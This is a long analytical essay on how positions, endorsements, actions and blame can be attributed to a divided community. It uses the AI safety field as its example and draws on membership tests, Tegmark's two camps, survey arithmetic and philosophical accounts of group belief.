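# How to attribute positions and actions to a divided community, with the AI safety field as the main example

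## What it means to say that the AI safety community holds a position

"The AI safety community" usually means the people who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), together with those who fund that work, argue about it online or campaign for it. Journalists, politicians and members of the community often speak of it as one party to a debate. They say that it fears human extinction, that it endorsed an open letter asking for a pause in AI training, or that it created OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. But the community's members disagree about a great deal and no organization decides for them, so it is not obvious what would make each of these three claims true.

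### Four kinds of attribution

An attribution is a statement that a group believes, wants, endorses or did something. For example, saying that the AI safety community fears extinction attributes an opinion to it. Strictly, an opinion is what one person thinks, and "position" is the better word for what people ascribe to a group or an organisation. On the plainest reading, the sentence about fear is true if the people in the community have that fear, even if none of them has done anything. The difficulty is finding out how many of them have it and how strongly.

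The sentence about the letter is more definite. An endorsement is approval of a particular text, policy or action at a particular time, and here both the text and the time are on record. The 2023 letter called on AI laboratories to stop training powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*, including Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Those signatures don't establish that "the community" endorsed the letter. Some signatories, such as Wozniak, are famous for other things, and a person could share every worry in the letter and still oppose a six-month pause.

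Creating a company is an action that particular people take once, with money and legal papers, which makes it awkward to attribute to a community whose members change over time. OpenAI was founded in 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, so a student who took up AI safety in 2024 may share the community's fears but cannot have had any part in the founding. Whether the community of 2015 had a part in it is much disputed, and the answer depends on who did what and how those people were related to the rest of the community.

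In a fourth kind of attribution, people blame or credit the community for something. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the police arrested a twenty-year-old man. A blog under his name had included posts about the risk of human extinction from AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some supporters of the technology industry, in the White House and in Silicon Valley, blamed AI's critics for creating a climate of fear. One of them told "the doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, to consider what they had "helped incite".

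Someone who makes a charge like that assumes that certain people said certain things, and that the attacker absorbed them and was moved by them to act. The accuser also judges that the speakers should have known better, and extends that judgement to everyone the word "doomers" covers, including people who never said anything of the sort. Praise for the community's early warnings similarly credits people who gave none.

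Writers often mix the four kinds without saying so. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, first attributes an opinion to the AI safety community, which it says has long worried that everyday concerns would crowd out extinction. It then attributes an action to the community, trying to get AI regulated through a handful of well-connected experts behind closed doors. Finally, it blames the community for leaving a vacuum for lobbyists, populists and radicals to fill by working out of sight. Yet the same article describes a disagreement over whether to involve the public. The commentator Anton Leicht rejects the idea of a popular movement, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known voices on extinction, have lately turned to the public. The article is well reported, and its general claims may hold for many people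 in the field, but they don't hold for everyone it quotes.

### Category, community and organisation

Attributing a position to a group is hard partly because "group" can mean at least three different things. Dog owners are a category. They share a feature, but most of them will never meet. The people who walk their dogs in the same park before work are a small community. They know each other by sight, recommend vets and warn each other about broken glass. Newcomers pick up the group's habits, but nobody admits or expels anyone. A kennel club is an organisation. It has a membership list, a subscription, rules, a committee that can pass a resolution about leashes and a secretary who can send the resolution to the newspaper. The same dog owner can belong to all three.

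Suppose somebody reports that dog owners, the kennel club and the regulars at the park each oppose a new leash law. The only way to check this for dog owners in general is to ask enough of them. For the club, one can read the minutes. If the committee had the power to decide and voted against the law, the club opposes it, even if half the members have never thought about leashes. The park regulars fall in between. Their views are more than a collection of separate opinions, because they talk to each other and some of them have more influence than others. But they keep no minutes and have no means of deciding as a group, so it is misleading to say that "the park regulars have decided to fight the law".

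The aftermath of the attack on Altman's home shows the difference. PauseAI, an organisation that campaigns for a halt to AI development, condemned the attack in its own name and stated that the suspect was not one of its activists. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement, according to the statement in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI had a strong reason to distance itself from him, so its statement is not neutral, but it is entitled to say who its activists are, and others could check the claim. Nobody can make such a statement for the AI safety community, because nobody has the standing to say who belongs to it.

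An organisation can also dismiss people. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, hired John Sherman to direct its public engagement and let him go a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and burn them down. Sherman said he regretted the language. No one could dismiss him from the AI safety movement, however, and he went on speaking and writing about AI risk. Transformer interviewed him at length about what the movement ought to do.

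### The AI safety field

The field is hard to define by its purpose alone. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examined the simplest definition, that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They found this definition appealing but in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations think and talk. The people whom outsiders usually have in mind share a more specific worry that AI systems more capable than humans could escape human control and do irreversible damage, up to human extinction. A threat on that scale is usually called an existential risk, or x-risk. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field first focused on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as humans intend.

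Much of the community formed online. In 2000 Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and later to reduce the danger from an unfriendly one. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias, and according to Timelines Wiki, his posts became seed material for the forum LessWrong. Many alignment researchers still gather there, and some publish their findings there first. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument about AI's dangers to a much larger readership with his book *Superintelligence*.

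Money came largely from philanthropy, especially from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes in which a donation or a career does the most good. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

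The third root was machine-learning research. In 2016 researchers published a widely read paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Russell founded a centre for the subject at the University of California, Berkeley. The name came to cover more as the field grew. According to *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI Security Institute, people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make work on existential risk respectable by grouping it with problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. By this account the effort partly succeeded, and one result was that the institute's other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. This is one participant's memory, but it explains why two people with the same job can both call themselves AI safety researchers and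 mean different things by it.

Outsiders also confuse the AI safety community with other groups. AI ethics is a separate field that grew out of the study of harms algorithms already cause, and its members have often criticized AI safety. Effective accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, and Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) places them at the optimistic end of the debate. The essay on "alignment" and "safety" includes a joke that ethicists mistake safety people for accelerationists, while accelerationists mistake them for ethicists.

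Today the field's members work for organisations with very different interests. Some work for the companies that build the most powerful systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Others work in universities, or in non-profit research institutes such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. Some work for governments. Paul Christiano, for example, who once worked at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others are campaigners. In March 2026 Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at a protest against the AI race outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which has safety researchers of its own.

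*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied the concept of an epistemic community, a network of experts with a claim to be heard on policy, to AI researchers at large. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* makes a stronger claim about the narrower field, arguing that the overlapping circles around effective altruism and existential risk now form one coherent epistemic community, with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It argues that forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain this community.

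That seems right as a description of how people enter the field and whom they read, but it doesn't show that they want the same things done. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts broad strategic questions and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. The sample is small and 2024 is not recent for this field, but later disputes also suggest that people in it disagree about AI policy, and even about how to describe their disagreement. The physicist Max Tegmark has divided the community into those who would race to superintelligence safely and those who would not race at all. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* replied that this division is counterproductive.

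The AI safety community has no formal way to settle on a position, because it has no membership roll, vote or authorised spokesperson. *Informal leadership structures and AI safety* (2026), an essay from inside the field, describes a loose collection of people and groups who recognise nobody as their leader. It nonetheless attributes influence to the main funder, which provides more than half of the money, to Anthropic, and to a circle of researchers around one shared office in Berkeley, none of whom asked to lead. The essay argues that the press and the public invent a spokesperson when no one has appointed one.

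One reader of the essay replied that an elected leadership would need a clear mandate, short terms and seats for the different factions, which one might identify by clustering survey answers. Another doubted that people who want to ban AI and people who want to align it belong to a single community. The closest thing to a membership roll may currently be the member list of the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong. The forum's moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough to be admitted.

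### What people do with such statements

Attributions to the community matter because people use them to assign blame, and when they do so carelessly, they blame people who had no part in what happened or who opposed it. The essay on informal leadership includes a guess that many Anthropic employees resent having to answer for "doomers" who demand much stricter regulation than they do. It is easy to see how employees could end up answering for the campaigners, because one name covers both groups and a critic who is angry with the campaigners finds the company easier to reach.

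People also use the name to lend authority to a policy. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* notes that lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to this community for solutions, and Leicht counts its credibility as expert opinion among its strongest assets. Saying that "the AI safety community" backs a bill uses that credibility to support it. If the backers are twelve people at two institutes, an honest writer says so, and a lawmaker can then ask what the others think.

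The third use is prediction. Someone told that the community wants a pause might expect its members to leave the AI companies, join protests and support any law that slows the technology down. Some do. Texas Public Radio reports that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in public and accused both firms of gambling with people's lives. Yet the protest outside Anthropic in March of that year drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, in a region where a large part of the field lives and works. The small turnout suggests that one can't predict who will protest from the claim that the community wants a pause. It is weaker evidence about what the people who stayed away think, since someone can want a pause and dislike marching.

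The community's support for laws is no easier to predict. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping AI too much. She reports that the sophisticated position among the people around her seems to be the reverse, with great concern about over-regulation. Some of them also think involving the public is dangerous. A senator who drafted a strict bill after reading that the AI safety community wants a pause might find members of that community testifying against it.

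## Who counts as a member of the community

Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety, 300 as independent researchers and 700 for AI companies. In a poll of all of them, 70% of the independent researchers favour a proposed law, but only 20% of the company staff do. If "the AI safety community" means the independent researchers, 210 of its 300 members support the law, and it is fair to say that the community does. If the term also covers company staff, another 140 supporters bring the total to 350 out of 1,000, or 35%, and it is no longer fair to say that the community supports the law.

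The two results differ only in the population counted, since each person's opinion is the same in both. If we count n company employees, 20% of them in favour, along with 300 other people, 210 of them in favour, overall support is (210 + 0.2n) / (300 + n). This falls to exactly half when n is 200. So two people who agree about what every individual thinks will report opposite majorities if one counts 150 employees and the other counts 250.

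Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Suppose that five years ago the companies employed only 100 of these people, and each group felt about the law as it does now. Support in the whole community would have been 57.5%. A reporter who compared the two years would write that the community had turned against the law, when the companies had only hired more people.

### Five tests of membership

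To say what share of the community holds a position, a writer must decide whom to count, and there is no agreed rule. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* points out that the subject has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the main research repositories. ETO, which tracks trends in AI research, had to write its own definition. People who talk about the community usually rely on one of five tests, often without noticing which. Each test misclassifies some people whom almost anyone familiar with the field could classify at once.

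The simplest test is self-description, but it includes a marketing consultant who adds "AI safety" to her profile because clients like it, and excludes a researcher quoted in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* as saying, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". What people call themselves also depends partly on which term is respectable at the time. According to the essay, the same researcher might have said the opposite five years earlier.

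Defining members by occupation requires someone to decide which jobs count, though it seems a firmer test because one can check who has a job in the field. When *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety researchers* appeared in 2022, readers disputed its figures for several institutes. The estimate for Epoch, which studies trends in AI, fell from ten people to four. Of five people listed at a Leverhulme centre, one was already counted at another institute, and one reader doubted that another was working on safety. Its successor, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, puts non-technical work such as policy and advocacy at 500 full-time equivalents in 49 organisations. That figure is useful as a rough size, but a few different judgements about whom to count would change it. The test of occupation also includes an engineer who stops a chatbot from swearing and has never thought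 about losing control of AI, if her team has "safety" in its name, but excludes a nurse who spends every evening organising protests against the AI race.

Safety staff at AI companies are hard to classify. They do much of the field's technical work, and some have studied alignment for years, but their salaries come from firms with a great deal to lose from regulation. They may not share their employers' views. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that someone at a leading company wanted to sign a statement against building superintelligence but feared for his career. In a reply, a person who evidently works at OpenAI rejected the statement as vague and argued that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy, but encouraged colleagues who agreed with the statement to sign it. I see no good reason to leave safety staff out, but I would report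 their answers separately because of their employers' financial interest.

A third test is whether someone takes money from AI safety funders. This would include an economist who studies automation on a grant from such a funder but thinks the talk of extinction is silly, and exclude a professor who has worked on alignment for ten years on a university salary. The test is also unclear about donors. A retired dentist who sends a hundred dollars a month to an alignment institute is a supporter, not a member. A donor who decides which institutes will exist is harder to place. According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped carry the field's ideas into the mainstream in 2022, before his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. He did no research, but he had more effect on the field than most people who did. Elon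 Musk, who put money into OpenAI at its founding, is hard to place for the same reason.

One can also define members as the people who take part in the community's forums and events. This definition comes closest to what separates a community from a category. But it includes a journalist who attends every conference, and a loose version would include the man arrested for the attack on Sam Altman's home because he posted messages on PauseAI's server. It also excludes many academics. According to Transformer, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, so a professor may work on the same problems without ever posting on its forums.

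Using conference papers to identify members produces the opposite error. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the proceedings of twelve conferences and left out preprints, so a researcher who publishes only on the Alignment Forum doesn't appear in their data. They classed 9,634 authors as working purely on safety, based on keywords in their papers. Only 1,233 of these had written two or more of the papers in the collection, so requiring a second paper would shrink the field by 87%.

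The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 pause letter, avoids some of this difficulty by naming individuals. Its *AI Existential Safety Community* page lists researchers who want AI to remain safe even if it outperforms people at almost every task. But this is only one organisation's list, and it leaves out full-time campaigners because it is for researchers.

### Shared belief

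The fifth test is what people believe. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* uses it when it describes the community as the people concerned that AI might be an existential risk. By this test, a schoolteacher who worries about that risk because of a documentary is a member, even if she has never met another member. The test excludes a researcher whose methods half the field uses if he thinks extinction is too unlikely to worry about.

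Defining membership by shared belief has a worse problem than misplacing these two people. If only those who fear extinction count as members, then "the AI safety community fears extinction" is true by definition, just as "vegetarians don't eat meat" is. A survey of members would find 100% agreement however many people in the field had doubts, because doubters wouldn't count as members. The community could also never change its mind. If nine out of ten members stopped worrying, the community would shrink by nine-tenths and the remaining members would be as worried as before.

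A writer can still define a group by one belief and study what else its members believe. "Most people who fear extinction from AI want a pause" is a claim that could turn out to be false. But the result depends on how strong the defining belief has to be. People who think extinction is likely are presumably keener on a pause than people who think it merely possible, so counting only the first group would show more support for a pause. Readers therefore need to know who was counted as fearing extinction.

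### Choosing the boundary afterwards

Any of these tests is usable if writers say which one they are using and apply it consistently. They shouldn't choose a test after they know whom it will include. For example, an engineer at an AI company might invent a good method for detecting when a model is lying, and a newsletter writer might call it a triumph of the AI safety community. A year later she speaks against a safety bill, and the same writer says that she is a company employee and was never really part of the community. Critics of the community can be just as inconsistent. They count her as a member when her employer does something reckless, but leave her out when they describe the community as a handful of outsiders who know nothing about building AI.

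Disowning her is a version of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone hears that a Scotsman has done something disgraceful and replies that no true Scotsman would do it. With that reply available, no evidence can damage the group's reputation. Counting people as members only when one wants to blame the group has the same flaw, since no evidence could then clear it.

Using the invented survey, a campaigner might say that the community has a thousand members and that 70% of them favour the law. Each figure is correct under some definition of the community, but combining them gives 700 supporters, twice the actual number.

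The same mistake is easy to make with real arguments. Tech Policy Press's *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* counts people with varying degrees of financial interest in the spread of AI as members, and argues that this variety makes the community's warnings harder to dismiss. The argument is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it must also count those people when they oppose a regulation. Likewise, anyone who counted Bankman-Fried as a member while he was donating can't exclude him because of the bankruptcy. A writer may decide that donors are not members, but must then apply that rule to him before the bankruptcy too.

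### Tegmark's two camps

Even if everyone agreed on who belongs to the AI safety community, its members would still disagree with each other. Tegmark made the best-known recent attempt to sort them in October 2025. He starts with people who "self-identify" as members and argues that they have increasingly split into two camps. Camp A favors racing to build superintelligence. Its members typically argue that someone is bound to build it, because of market competition, weak regulation or China, and that their own company or country had better be first. Camp B opposes the race, expecting it to end in loss of control, tyranny or extinction. In Tegmark's account, Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to want binding standards like those for new medicines. He complains that most people, including powerful ones, miss this distinction and only ask whether someone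 is for or against AI.

Tegmark draws the boundary widely. He names Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Altman, who run Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among the members of Camp A who signed a 2023 statement on extinction. A narrower boundary would exclude these three as people the community is trying to restrain, and Camp A looks much smaller without them and their employees.

Many readers replied that the division leaves out their view. One, responding to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, wanted people to try hard for global coordination and also invest in safety in case coordination fails, and thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop on its own. Another proposed a third group for people who are uncertain whether stopping the race or aligning superintelligence is more feasible, and who work to get both efforts enough resources. Raemon, a forum member,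 noted that the scheme doesn't separate those who would never build superintelligence from those who would wait until it was safe. Others answered that both of these groups want a halt for now and can argue about the rest once they have it.

These replies show that some people fall outside the two camps, but not how many, since readers who fit into a camp had less reason to reply. Tegmark claimed only that people have increasingly split, which can be true despite some exceptions.

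A more awkward dispute arose over the proposed third group. One commenter called it fake, arguing that nearly everyone who professes its view in fact supports racing. The commenter was trying to describe clusters of people and organisations, and thought the other side was describing positions. Both descriptions are legitimate, but they need different evidence. What people say is fairly good evidence of their positions, but placing them in a cluster requires knowing where they work, whom they fund and what they do when the two aims conflict. Nobody in the exchange produced enough evidence of that kind to support a claim about nearly everyone who professes the view.

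Others objected to the effect of asking the question. Raemon thought the distinction worth tracking, but worried that a title asking people which side they are on would help create the sides. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* tries to avoid this by sorting plans instead of people. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. One person can support both, and the post argues that even people with more hope in Plan 2 might do more good by investing in Plan 1, which gets far less money. It warns that asking "Which side are you on?" could push sincere supporters of Plan 2 closer to colleagues who want to win the race for status.

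There is slight evidence for this fear. Someone who shared *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that most of effective altruism was in Camp A, so he no longer considered himself an effective altruist. One such departure changes nothing, but if many opponents of racing left for the same reason, people who favour racing would make up a larger share of the movement, and the departures would have made the complaint more accurate.

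One reply in Tegmark's defence welcomed the division because it broke up a nominal alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who don't. I find this persuasive for policy, because a lawmaker who hears that "AI safety people" support her needs to know whether they would stop the race or try to win it. It is less persuasive as a guide to membership. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's earlier labels, "Orthodox" and "Reform", had much the same problem. One reader, in *Benefits/Risks of Scott Aaronson's Orthodox/Reform Framing*, agreed with six statements on one side of the list and two on the other.

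### AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers in AI ethics are the hardest to place. They work to make AI less harmful, which sounds like AI safety, but many of them would reject that label. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think AI safety ought to include research on bias and privacy. They distinguish the concept people believe they are applying from the one they actually use to sort cases. Many safety researchers would agree, if asked, that their field covers any harm from AI, yet they treat work on bias as marginal. Asking them to define the field therefore won't show whom they count as members.

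Some people in AI safety see the wider definition as a threat. In 2024 Yudkowsky told Semafor that most people who work on AI bias had been "very scornful of extinction risk from AI". He guessed in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that they were widening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. That motive is hard to verify, but he was right that a wider term changes what "AI safety people think" means.

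In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) reject the stereotype of two opposing sides. In this stereotype, one side cares about present social harms, traces them to society and dismisses the hype about AI, while the other cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes the hype. Bristow and colleagues accept that there are real differences. The main one may be how likely people think AI is to escape control, since disputes about urgency and money follow from that. But people's views on many separate questions, such as whether AI companies hold too much power or whether powerful models should be open to everyone, combine in ways that fit neither side of the stereotype. There are also more than two groups, including security professionals, regulators and open-source developers, and people on both the political left and right take uncontrollable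 AI seriously. Bristow and colleagues warn that the stereotype could become self-fulfilling if people sort themselves to match it.

The strongest evidence that AI safety and AI ethics are separate communities comes from co-authorship. Among authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a group. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The separation is real, though the second comparison suggests that it is not enormous. Both figures measure whom people work with, and are only weak evidence of what they think.

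The same data give some support to the idea of a false binary. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 2,328, or 51%, were neither purely safety nor purely ethics. This count is generous because a single keyword from the other field's list is enough to make an author mixed, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that different categories could have produced different results. Still, anyone who treats AI ethics as the other side has to decide which side those 2,328 people belong to. Over the whole collection, the community has 9,634 authors if only the purely safety ones count, and 20,690 if all of them do.

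## A group's position as the sum of its members' opinions

Once a writer has decided who belongs to the AI safety community, the obvious way to find out what it thinks is to ask its members and count the answers. This method rests on what philosophers call the summative account, which says that a group's position consists in the opinions of enough of its members. On this account, "the community wants a pause" is true if enough members want one. Most people who use such sentences probably mean something like this. But the account has well-known problems, and even someone who accepts it has to find out what the members think, which is harder for AI safety than one might expect.

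The philosopher Anthony Quinton gave the account its classic form in 1975. Broncano-Berrocal's *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief* takes two examples from him. "The French middle class is thrifty" is about individual people, and it is true if all or most middle-class French people are thrifty, or if the most influential of them are. "The British aristocracy is hierarchically arranged" is different, because no individual aristocrat can be hierarchically arranged. Quinton thought that statements about what a group believes or wants are always like the one about thrift, in that they indirectly describe the minds of the group's members.

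His formula, however, includes two standards that can give different answers. Suppose that forty of the fifty people in a small research field oppose a treaty, while the ten best-known researchers support it. The field opposes the treaty if we go by "most" members, but supports it if we go by "the most influential". Later philosophers turned these standards into separate versions of the account.

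### Counting members and weighting them

The simplest version of the account requires all or most members to share the belief. Broncano-Berrocal prefers "a significant percentage", which he leaves vague on purpose because people disagree about what percentage is enough.

This version treats every member alike, which doesn't suit many organisations. In an example Broncano-Berrocal adapts, the US Supreme Court's rules let the Chief Justice choose who writes its opinion in a case. Chief Justice Roberts chooses Justice Kagan, but Justice Scalia, who has no such right, tells Justice Thomas to write it. Both Kagan and Thomas publish, but only Kagan's text is an opinion of the Court. Members with the authority to settle what a group holds are its operative members. In the operative version of the account, a group believes something if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members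 believe it.

Even operative members may not count equally. Broncano-Berrocal imagines a group of ten whose rules give an expert's opinion five points and anyone else's one point. Two experts believe a claim and the eight others reject it. The claim wins by ten points to eight and becomes the group's opinion, although 80% of the members think it is false. If the experts had four points each, they would tie with the majority, and with three they would lose. In the weighted version, a group believes something if and only if the members who believe it have enough combined weight to determine its position. An unweighted count is the special case in which everyone has the same weight.

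His larger example has twenty members, including ten experts whose opinions are worth between two and ten points each. A claim wins by 31 points to 30 even though fifteen members, including seven of the experts, reject it. If one of the non-experts who accept it changed her mind, the group's official opinion would reverse.

In Broncano-Berrocal's examples, the points come from the group's own rules. The AI safety community has no such rules, so anyone who gives senior researchers extra weight has to make the weights up, and the result can depend on the weights they choose. Suppose twenty senior people oppose a pause and eighty others favour it. The pause wins by 80 to 60 if a senior opinion counts three times, and loses by 80 to 100 if it counts five times. Someone who has worked on alignment for ten years presumably knows more about it than a student who read his first paper last month.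 That is a good reason to listen more to the experienced researcher about how dangerous AI is, but it doesn't justify reporting the view of twenty people as the view of a hundred.

### Secret opinions and identical committees

Margaret Gilbert has been the most persistent critic of the summative account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* illustrates one of her objections with a philosophy department. Every member believes that eating meat is immoral, but no one admits it because they fear how colleagues and students would react. It would be strange to say that the department holds this belief, even though every member does.

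A more complex version of the account tries to deal with this by adding common knowledge. Most members must hold the belief, and everyone in the group must know that most do, know that everyone else knows it, and so on. The philosophers don't meet the second condition, so on this version the department has no such belief.

Broncano-Berrocal replies with a similar case that points the other way. Every member of a company's board finds the chief executive obnoxious, but they are nice to him because the next promotion depends on it, and each assumes that the others like him. When a major shareholder sends them a questionnaire, each member writes that he finds the chief executive obnoxious but the others find him nice. The shareholder concludes that the board thinks the chief executive is obnoxious, which seems a good way to put it. Broncano-Berrocal argues that our reactions to invented cases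 can't settle whether common knowledge is necessary, since small changes to the story change the reaction.

The difference may be partly in what people want to know. The shareholder wants the directors' honest opinion of one man. Someone who wants to know whether the philosophy department would sign a petition against eating meat would be badly misled if told that the department considers it immoral, because nobody there would dare to propose signing.

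The same problem could arise in AI safety. If many company employees are like the one Tegmark described, who was afraid to sign a statement against superintelligence, an anonymous survey could show that most of the field wants a pause, to the surprise of everyone in it. The community would have wanted a pause all along on the simple version, but on the common-knowledge version it would start to want one only after people had read the results. Until then, nobody could have relied on the others' support, though the conclusion still sounds odd. Broncano-Berrocal gives another reason to drop the common-knowledge requirement. Members of large, loose groups rarely have common knowledge of each other's opinions, yet we attribute beliefs to such groups all the time, as when a commentator writes that almost half the Russian population believes it would struggle without government assistance.

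Requiring common knowledge doesn't answer another of Gilbert's objections. In her example, a company sets up one committee to write a dress code and another to assess its new phone system, and by coincidence the two have the same members. All of them think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that they agree. The Dress Code committee holds this view, but the Phone committee, one would think, has no view about spandex. Since the members' opinions and their knowledge of each other's opinions are the same in both committees, any version of the account based only on these gives the same result for both.

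Some defenders of the summative account accept the odd result. Jennifer Lackey, as Broncano-Berrocal explains, denies that a committee's official task limits what it can believe. On her view, a group can believe whatever its members can. The Phone committee would then disapprove of spandex, though announcing this would not be part of its job. Angelo Corlett has also criticised examples of this kind and defended the simple account, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy most theorists side with Gilbert.

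The objection matters less for communities, where it is mostly a warning about wording. Even if most AI safety researchers prefer cats to dogs, "The AI safety community prefers cats" would be an odd way to report it, because readers would look for a connection between the preference and AI safety. "Most AI safety researchers prefer cats" reports the same count without suggesting a connection.

Gilbert also argues that a group can hold a view that none of its members hold. Politicians who personally oppose a ban may all vote for it because their constituents demand it, and we would probably say that they, as a group, believe in the ban. She explains such cases by the members' joint commitment to uphold a view as a body, rather than by their individual opinions. Summativists usually answer that the politicians have accepted or decided something without believing it. Broncano-Berrocal imagines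 a naked king who appears before his dress code committee. A menacing guard asks whether the royal clothes are suitable for dinner, and everyone nods. It is natural to say that the committee is lying, and to lie it must believe that what it says is false. The summativ2 reply seems right about belief, but it leaves open whether a group's official position has to be a belief.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

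Members may also reach the same conclusion for conflicting reasons. Lackey describes an English department in which everyone agrees that Sarah Peters is the best candidate for a job. Half think she is highly qualified. The other half think she is hopeless and want to sabotage the department, so by "best" they mean the most damaging. Lackey says the department doesn't believe Peters is the best candidate, and Lackey's version of the account requires the members' reasons, taken together, to be consistent.

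Broncano-Berrocal thinks this is too strict. He imagines three students who measure the angles of a triangle. One correctly gets 60 degrees for each. The second misreads the protractor and gets 61, and the third has a faulty protractor and gets 62. Their measurements are incompatible, but all three conclude that the angles, and therefore the sides, are equal. It would be pedantic to deny that the group believes the triangle is equilateral.

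The reasons behind an opinion often matter more for a political question than they do for the triangle. If 60% of AI safety researchers in a survey opposed a bill, half of them because they thought it was too weak and half because they thought it went too far, it would be true that "most AI safety researchers oppose the bill." But a legislator who weakened the bill in response would please half of those opponents and anger the rest. Nobody could have predicted this from the percentage, so a survey about a policy should also ask people for their reasons.

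### Broncano-Berrocal's pluralism

Broncano-Berrocal proposes that the versions of the summative account describe different kinds of group belief, and that a group can have more than one kind. A dominant belief is one that a significant percentage of all members hold. An operative belief is one that a significant percentage of the operative members hold. An authorised belief is one held by enough of the members whose opinions have the weight to determine the group's position.

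He gives the example of people arguing about whether Facebook believes that remote work is less efficient. One person says it does, because its leadership thinks so. Another objects that most employees and shareholders disagree with the leadership. In a variation, most directors and major shareholders think remote work is less efficient, but Mark Zuckerberg disagrees and has the final say. In both cases, the people arguing could agree about what every individual at Facebook thinks. They disagree about whose beliefs determine what Facebook believes.

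Broncano-Berrocal also imagines a future Catholic Church in which most ordinary members want women to be bishops, while the hierarchy forbids it and regards the majority's view as heresy. "The Church believes that women should not be bishops" would then be true of its authorised belief and false of its dominant belief. Broncano-Berrocal argues that this is not a contradiction, because the Church would have two beliefs of different kinds, which is no more mysterious than a government disagreeing with its voters. The answer is convincing, but if "the Church believes" can mean any of three things, a reader cannot tell from the phrase alone which is meant, and a careful writer has to add who in the Church believes it.

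The distinction also matters for assigning blame. If a belief is shameful, the people to blame are those who hold it, and they may be most of the members or only the few who set the official line.

According to Broncano-Berrocal, the three kinds coincide when every member has equal power to determine the group's position, as is often the case in loosely organised groups. The AI safety community is loosely organised, but its members have very unequal influence; its main funder, for example, can decide whether an institute survives. But nobody, including the funder, has authority over what the community thinks about a treaty. Since no one can authorise a belief and there are no operative members distinct from the rest, only dominant belief is left. A summative claim about the community's opinion therefore has to be a claim about how many of its members hold that opinion.

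### What share is enough

How many that must be is a question without a precise answer. Broncano-Berrocal considers the referendum in which Britain voted by 52% to 48% to leave the European Union. A newspaper could print "Brits believe the UK should leave the European Union", and many readers would accept it. Others would say that 52% isn't enough. They would all know the result, so they would really be disagreeing about how to use the words. (They might also object that 52% of the votes is not 52% of the British, since children and people who stayed at home cast none.)

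Many readers will use a statement about what a group thinks to guess what a particular member thinks. If they hear that the British want to leave the EU and assume this of everyone who voted, they will be wrong about 48 voters in every 100. If a share *s* of a group holds a view and the rest reject it, the chance that two randomly chosen members disagree is 2*s*(1 − *s*). At 52%, that chance is 49.9%, almost the same as in an evenly split group. At 80% it is 32%, and at 90% it is 18%. So "the community thinks" is a poor summary of a narrow majority, even though such a majority is enough to win a vote.

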